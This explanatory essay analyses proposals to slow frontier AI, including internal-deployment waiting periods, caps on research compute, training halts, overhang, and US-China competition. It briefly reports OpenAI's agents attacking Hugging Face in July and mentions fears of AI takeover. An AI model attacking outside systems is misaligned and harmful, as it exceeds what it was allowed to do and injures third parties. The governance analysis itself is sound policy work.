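Speeding up programming is different from coming up with research ideas. Much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Lorica notes that the findings may not carry over to more complex work, and choosing a research idea is more complex.

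Anthropic's pace could have doubled even if agents only wrote the code and ran the experiments while people chose what to try. If the work was divided that way, the research loop still depends on those people. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### The modelled delays

The estimates of how long each measure would delay AI progress come from AI Futures Project or from people using its forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the current design, a simulation that predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. In the simulation, researchers, AI agents and experiments produce better methods, which, along with more chips, raise the effective compute of the best AI. The improved AI then does more of the research. To estimate a delay, a forecaster runs the simulation with and without a restriction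 and compares the dates when AI reaches the milestones.

The forecasters use different milestones. Lifland uses two. The first is effectively full automation of AI research, when a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the best human researchers with no AI. The second is when AI beats top experts at virtually every task and can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock ran the same model to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

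| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late, research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before each new model may do AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
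| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", when AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply | About a year | Dean and Larsen |

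Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, and the waiting periods matter only if companies maintain them throughout the takeoff. Anthropic has promised its 14-day waiting period only as an experiment.

A waiting period causes so little delay because research continues with the previous model. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model takes six months of research by people working without AI. Model A doubles the pace of that research, B makes it four times as fast, C eight times and D sixteen. Without a waiting period, B arrives after 3 months, C after 4.5, D after 5.25 and E after about 5.6.

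If researchers must wait two months before using each new model, B still arrives at month 3, but they have to keep using A until month 5. Between months 3 and 5 they get four months' worth of work done on C. They finish the rest with B and complete C at month 5.5, one month late. They can't use C until month 7.5, so they build all of D with B and complete it at month 7, which is 1.75 months late. E arrives at month 8, about 2.4 months late.

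The delay grows with each generation, so later milestones in the table are delayed longer. A rule that applied to a single model would cause far less delay. But the company never stops its research, because it always has a fairly good AI researcher available. In the example, each model is twice as good at research as the one before. Gould and Bostock attribute their result to the previous model being only slightly behind, since a smaller gap means the company loses less by waiting. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two hoped for in the September essay.

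Longer waits also produce a little less delay per day. In Gould and Bostock's runs, each day of waiting adds about 2.6 days of delay under the 14-day rule and 2.1 under the 60-day rule. Lifland still recommends a longer period than Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

The six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities the least because the rest of the research loop continues. Researchers keep using the best existing model to improve their methods, and the run that starts in January uses six weeks of those improvements. Comparing the delay with a waiting period is a little unfair, since Anthropic delayed one run and the waiting period would apply to every model. Amodei also gave security and alignment as the reasons for the delay, and six weeks of work on those could be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

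Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. One likely reason is that the AI Futures Model, in its usual form, multiplies all the training compute a company has accumulated by the efficiency of its latest methods. A six-week gap hardly changes either number. In reality, a new method improves only the training that comes after it.

### Why the cap buys a year

Dean and Larsen would limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing. In their invented example of a company today, that research takes 64%, so the cap would cut it by more than three-quarters. By Greenblatt's rule, the company would then find new methods at about 52% of its old speed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives computing slightly more weight, estimating that a company with about 3.5 times a rival's computing might do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability,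 compared with 1.8 times under Greenblatt's rule. By either estimate, the cap would roughly halve the speed of research from the first day.

A year's delay looks reasonable on a rough check. If a company's total computing grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, it takes about a year to grow by the factor of 4.3 that separates 64% from 15%. A capped company would therefore have about as much research computing as it would otherwise have had a year earlier, and after a year it would be back at today's amount. A fixed percentage delays the company without stopping it, so a regulator who wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage.

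The cap also depends on continued deployment, because the chips taken from research need another use. Dean and Larsen's second example cuts capabilities research to 19% of the chips and raises customers' share from 19% to 51%, while safeguard classifiers and other research get 11% each. This is a milder version of AI Futures Project's proposal to use every chip to serve customers.

Dean and Larsen call the one-year estimate rough. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to put more durable rules in place.

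### What would make the figures wrong

Every delay in the table depends on how much AI adds to research. At one extreme, in Whitfill and colleagues' model, only computing produces new methods, so researchers with an older AI would do just as well and a waiting period would cause no delay. At the other extreme, if each new AI were a far better researcher than the last, the wait would set the company back more and cause more delay than the table shows. The AI Futures Model seems to have underestimated the loop until November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but could not reach strong conclusions.

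The milestone dates are also uncertain. Simulating the arrival of AI that fully automates programming requires an estimate of how much effective compute that would take. The original model based this estimate on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. Their preferred method now starts from how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. It takes the gain above normal speed (0.5 for an engineer who works 1.5 times as fast), estimates how quickly that gain doubles, and extends the trend to the level of full automation. Companies may overstate these speed-ups. An error here should affect the delays less than the dates, because it shifts the arrival dates with and without a halt in the same direction.

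The result for waiting periods also depends on progress being fairly smooth. If a company made a sudden leap, the model in its waiting period might be much better than the one its researchers had to use, and two months without it would noticeably slow their work.

All the figures also assume that companies obey, and Lifland's assume that a waiting period covers every small improvement, which Amodei's proposed law might not do. One way to close that gap, proposed in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), is to apply the waiting period to a family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company that improved its model by 2% a week would soon come under the rule.

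### Capping the chips or blocking the model

Amodei's waiting period and the cap proposed by Dean and Larsen would slow the same loop, and people who want a slowdown disagree about which to push for. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, favours blocking internal deployment over moving computing away from research, but mostly discusses blocking deployment as part of a system based on risk assessments. Lifland and Dean (2026) rushed out *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* because of a post by Hubinger.

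Lifland and Dean compare a cap on the percentage of computing used for capabilities research with two limits on the models that may do that research: a lag, which is a minimum age, and a freeze, which is a fixed ceiling on capability. They judge the cap about as good as a lag or a freeze, or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine the cap with one of the other limits, because the cap slows research at once and the other limits bring long-term and structural benefits. They consider the options so close that campaigners should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

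In the example with models A to E, the two-month wait had no effect on B and made C one month late, so a lag does little at first and more as the loop speeds up. A cap takes effect immediately, which matters if the forecasters are right that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027.

A limit on internal use can also give developers time to test a new model, a benefit the delay figures leave out. Under a cap, staff may give research work to a new model on the day it is ready, even if nobody has tested it properly and it might have the faults that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July. Under annawang's proposal, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and for a fixed number of days could use that version only for safety tests. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since more capable models have faults that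 are harder to find quickly, such as those that appear only in swarms or on long tasks. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early, for example to counter a harmful model already at large.

The developer could keep training the model while waiting. Blocking training too would give the developer a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused.

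Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, disputes that a lag is easier to check than a cap, even though a lag doesn't require measuring how many chips go to research. An auditor would have to make sure that none of the company's internal work ran on a restricted model, which means accounting for every chip and telling internal work from customers' work. The auditor would also have to check that staff were not buying research help from another company's public model, or having their own public model do AI research outside the company and bringing the results back in. Applying the lag to customers as well would block the second workaround but would also delay public access.

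The cap's weak point is the definition of capabilities research. Dean and Larsen count any computing that helps capabilities, even if it also helps safety, and admit there are many edge cases. Each disclosure would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that a company had not classed as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percentage points of total computing, a company capped at 15% could be using 21%. By Greenblatt's rule, it would then find methods about 16% faster than at 15%, which would weaken the cap but not make it useless.

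Hubinger's preference makes most sense if the main fear is what a particular new model might do inside the company. If the main fear is the overall speed of research, the case for the cap is stronger, and Tadepalli's argument adds to it.

If governments also stop large training runs, a waiting period would soon have no effect, because no new models would arrive and the existing ones would all finish their waits within 90 days. A freeze would still work, but only if it barred the models that staff already use, so that companies had to go back to older ones. Dean and Larsen's cap would limit both the experiments and the agents that run them, because it counts internal inference for capabilities research toward the same 15%.

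## Revenue, rivals and catching up after a halt

A halt delays AI only while companies keep to it, and the delay lasts only if they don't make up the lost time afterwards. Sales of finished models affect both, because they help pay for training new ones.

### How sales pay for training

Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure comes from press reports. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing that quarter, almost $7 billion less than its revenue.

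A halt on all outside use would end this income. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had about $131 billion in hand, enough for more than three years of computing at the third quarter's rate. But its computing bill has been growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued, the money would last only a little over a year, even if Anthropic paid for nothing else.

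A deployment halt of a few weeks would therefore do little to slow training. A halt of a year or more would deprive training of funds unless investors made up the shortfall. Investors have already put $141 billion into Anthropic, though presumably because they expect large sales.

Pausing only new releases costs much less, because older models keep earning, as the spending of Ramp's customers showed.

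The same income makes a training halt affordable. Under the AI Futures Project's rule that every chip must serve outside customers, a company could sell the computing it now uses for research. Anthropic would have a great deal to sell, and it may have buyers. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei would rather risk being unable to meet all the demand than buy too many chips. Prices would probably fall, though, if every developer began selling its research computing in the same month.

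The chips that companies have already promised to buy are a harder problem. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Williams notes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for them. Third-quarter sales were about $67 billion at an annual rate. In February, Amodei said that a company that bought computing on the assumption of tenfold yearly growth could go bankrupt if its forecast was "off by a year". A one-year training halt could put forecasts off by about that much if customers wouldn't pay much more for models that had stopped improving. A government that imposed a halt might have to let companies renegotiate their contracts, and it should expect them to lobby hard against the halt.

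If sales hold up, Anthropic comes out of the halt richer. At the third quarter's margin over computing costs, a year-long halt would leave it up to $28 billion for its other costs and for a bigger first training run afterward.

### What piles up during a halt

Critics of training halts often expect capability to jump when a halt ends. Chip makers keep selling better chips during a halt and researchers keep finding better methods, so the first training run afterwards could be much larger and more efficient than the last one before it. People call this unused potential an overhang.

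AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. A limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. The limit must end suddenly or companies must find a way around it, and they must be able to catch up with where they would have been without it.

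The size of the backlog depends partly on the price of computing. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/2.5) during a halt of t years, which is about 1.3 for one year and 16 for ten.

Chips have lately improved faster than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the gain in performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, which would mean a factor of 1.5 after one year and 54 after ten. The ten-year figure is very uncertain, since Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66% a year gives a factor of anywhere from 22 to 159. The gains are also uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. After a one-year halt, companies might get hardly any more computing for the same money, or twice as much.

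Companies also spend more on chips each year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's count. That figure already includes the effect of better prices, so multiplying it by the price improvement would count cheaper chips twice. If sales keep growing at this rate, the world's stock of AI chips will also grow about 2.5-fold during a one-year halt. Even if sales stopped growing when the halt began, the stock would nearly double within the year, because recent purchases make up so much of it.

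Better methods add to the backlog. In an ordinary year, the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold and, by Epoch AI's best guess, methods become ten times as efficient, so effective compute grows about fiftyfold. The table compares this growth with the backlog at the end of three different one-year halts. The last column gives progress in doublings.

| What stops for a year | Growth in chips | Growth in efficiency of methods | Backlog of effective compute | Share of an ordinary year's progress |
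|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 2.5 | 10 | 25 | 82% |
| Large runs and nine tenths of research computing | 2.5 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 44% |
| The same, plus all growth in chips | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 21% |

The first row shows the halt that critics have in mind, which leaves research and chip-buying alone and loses most of its effect the day it ends. But the shares are upper limits, because they assume that a company could immediately turn the whole backlog into a good model. AI Impacts doubts this because developers learn from each run how to do the next, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Methods tested only in small experiments may also work less well than expected in a large run.

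Successful models bring a company revenue, investors, talented staff and data about how people use them, which all help it make the next model. AI Impacts thinks these feedback loops make full catch-up after a halt less realistic. If a company halts training but keeps selling its models, it keeps the revenue and user data, so it would be better placed to catch up than if it had stopped selling them too.

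There is little historical evidence on how large the jump after a halt would be. AI Impacts doubts that there is a close precedent, meaning a technology whose main input kept growing while something outside held it back. The nearest case is land speed records, which caught up only partly and temporarily.

Chips for running models can also build up during a halt. According to a comment under the AI Impacts essay, GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, the first new model could start with 2.5 times as many copies. This matters most for a model good enough to do AI research, because the extra copies could start work on its successor immediately.

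### Shrinking the jump

Governments can influence AI Impacts' first condition. A halt could end abruptly because it expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it out of fear after news of a foreign breakthrough. Anyone designing a limit should therefore decide in advance what comes after it. AI Impacts suggests a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety tests for each training run.

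After a halt, a cap on the size of training runs can limit how quickly companies put new chips to use, but it can't stop them from using new methods. If training methods became ten times more efficient during a year-long halt, the cap would have to start at a tenth of the old maximum to keep the first new model level with the old ones. Few governments would find that easy to explain to companies that had just gone a year without training.

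Limiting growth in the number of chips reduces the backlog itself, and the effect outlasts the halt. Epoch AI estimates that one-gigawatt data centres take about two years to build. xAI finished Colossus, its cluster of over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but Epoch AI considers one to two years more typical at that size. A company that had stopped building therefore couldn't return to the old trend immediately after the halt just by spending more. But the limit would also leave customers with less computing, which would reduce the income that makes a training halt bearable.

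This matters most for long international agreements. AI Futures Project calls the computing that an agreement leaves idle "dry tinder" because it could feed a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Its long-term plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side would stand to lose its chips if the deal broke down. The group thinks a purely domestic slowdown needs such a mechanism less because it would last only about a year.

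A halt delays AI development even if companies later make up part of the lost time. If a company stops for 12 months and makes up half of the lost year in the six months after it restarts, every milestone after that arrives six months late. Safety researchers also get the full 12 months of the halt to work. But during the catch-up, the company packs a year's progress into six months, so everyone has half as long to test each new capability and respond to it.

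Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on when the fast progress comes. Like Calero, AI Impacts thinks time is most valuable just before AI reaches very dangerous capabilities. A halt wastes little if it ends well short of that level and the backlog runs out before companies reach it. If the backlog instead speeds companies through the last stretch before that level, the halt could leave people worse off than steady progress would have. This risk is a good reason to end a halt gradually, but a weak reason not to halt.

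### When only some companies stop

AI Impacts points out that a company's ability to catch up after a pause also determines whether it loses its lead. If it can jump back to where it would have been, rivals gain on it only for a while. If it can only resume at the old pace, it loses its lead, but there is no overhang to cause a sudden jump. The objections that a halt leads to a dangerous jump and that it hands the race to somebody else therefore conflict, so a critic can hold both in part but not in full.

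Estimates differ on how much of a lead over Chinese developers American developers could lose in a halt. The Hoover Institution's *America and China* puts the lead at six to nine months, and the AI Futures Project estimates four to eight. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may widen the gap to as much as nine months.

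tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, would rather ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide what Chinese models can do into two parts. One comes from China's own chips, data and talent. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, spying, training environments bought from American firms, help from American models, and distillation. The larger the second part, the more an American slowdown also slows China.

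According to Epoch AI, a developer short of computing power can invent better methods than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on their models' answers, but only the first could take it past the leader. If American models stopped improving, a company that relied on the other two would nearly catch up, then have to invent better methods itself to improve further.

The AI Futures Project expects that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Covering a lead of four to eight months in that time would mean moving at between a third and two thirds of China's present speed, which would imply that American work supplies the rest.

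The evidence behind such estimates is thin. The essay *America First* (2026), which argues that pacing American models might be enough to slow progress everywhere, calls its own argument speculation. It also credits Chinese developers with techniques that American ones have since adopted. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but the analysts in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) don't think this is the only explanation for the companies' progress. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists other ways Chinese developers make up for a shortage of computing power, including smuggled chips, remote use of foreign hardware, and chips made at home. An American training halt would not prevent any of these.

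Rivals can distill a model only if they can query it, so halting training and halting deployment affect copying differently. If training halts but sales continue, rivals can keep copying the best models while those models stop improving, and the rule that all chips must serve customers would make even more of their answers available. Withholding a new model keeps its answers from rivals, though they may still be able to steal its weights. A government worried mainly about foreign rivals might therefore want to limit release as well as training, even though those limits cost its companies revenue.

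Once a rival passes the frozen models, revenue is also at risk. Customers who are slow to leave an old model may still switch to a clearly better one, and they can run it on their own machines if its developer has published the weights. By then, the halt also no longer limits what criminals can use.

Any single company that stops faces the same pressure. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's stock market filing in October committed it to letting evaluators inside but left any slowdown to the industry as a whole. Anthropic also said in the filing that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI helped to improve its AI. Five weeks later it delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks on its own. It was evidently willing to accept some loss, but it would lose far less from that delay than from a halt long enough for rivals to pass it.

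### The nine-to-one argument

In an article for Forethought published at the end of October, Parrack argues that the United States can slow down without too much harm to its strategic position. Parrack takes the safety case for granted and considers only national strategy. In Parrack's view, the country's lead of a few months over China in models matters less than its lead of several years in computing power, where its advantage is about nine to one.

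That advantage should help research even during a slowdown. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. If both spend the same share on research, the American company could match its rival's pace with about 29% of its usual research computing and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

Dean and Larsen's proposed cap, which would divide their example company's research computing by 4.3, goes slightly beyond that margin. By Parrack's estimate of how computing speeds up research, if the Chinese company made no cut, the American one would do research about 10% more slowly than its rival at equal capability. The American company's existing lead would make up for so small a difference for a long time. A complete halt is different because even nine times as many chips would produce no new models if none could be used for training.

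The other half of the argument concerns deployment. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China put half of its computing into research and American companies together matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much computing left for deployment. If three American companies each matched it, the figure would be 15. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) supports this half of the argument, finding that total computing matters for spreading AI widely and that companies use only a fraction of it to train frontier models.

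Parrack also doubts that companies would lose much time by going slower. Failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A lead that China could take overnight by stealing weights or copying methods isn't worth much, and a slower pace would give American companies time to secure it.

RAND's figures from 2025 give the United States 77% of the computing in its comparison and China 12%, a ratio of about six to one. The Hoover Institution puts the ratio at seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one.

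How China's chips are spread among its companies may matter more than the total. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only to concentrate enough computing in one company for it to match American models, and that China already has enough for training runs on around 100,000 chips, roughly the size of the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. If China pooled all its computing while five American companies split nine times as much evenly, each American company would have 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. By Parrack's estimate, each would then do research about 1.35 times as fast as the Chinese project, instead of 1.9 times. However, pooling would leave very little computing for Chinese customers, and CSIS expects a frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, which would make national totals important again.

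The ratio could also shrink if export controls failed. The AI Futures Project thinks China will need many years to build machines that match those used to make the most advanced chips, so smuggling is the more immediate worry. A slowdown that relies on a lead in chips therefore depends on enforcing export controls, which is separate from restricting AI training.

In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) rejects any slowdown. He argues that the United States could always have caught up with Soviet missiles by building more of its own, but that a country behind in self-improving AI would have worse tools for catching up. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, as saying that a country which loses its lead in AI may never recover it. Anthropic's evidence that AI is already speeding up research makes this a serious worry. But AI systems that do research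 run on chips, and a country with several times as many chips can run several times as many of these systems. It could probably recover from a small deficit, though not from one of several generations.

AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. That would work only if American officials knew how good China's unreleased models were. Speeding up again would also be a sudden reversal, which is the first of AI Impacts' two conditions for a jump. The companies would be rushing through the most dangerous capabilities in the middle of a race.

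An agreement with China would remove the need for that plan, but the nine-to-one lead makes one harder to reach. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to get one.
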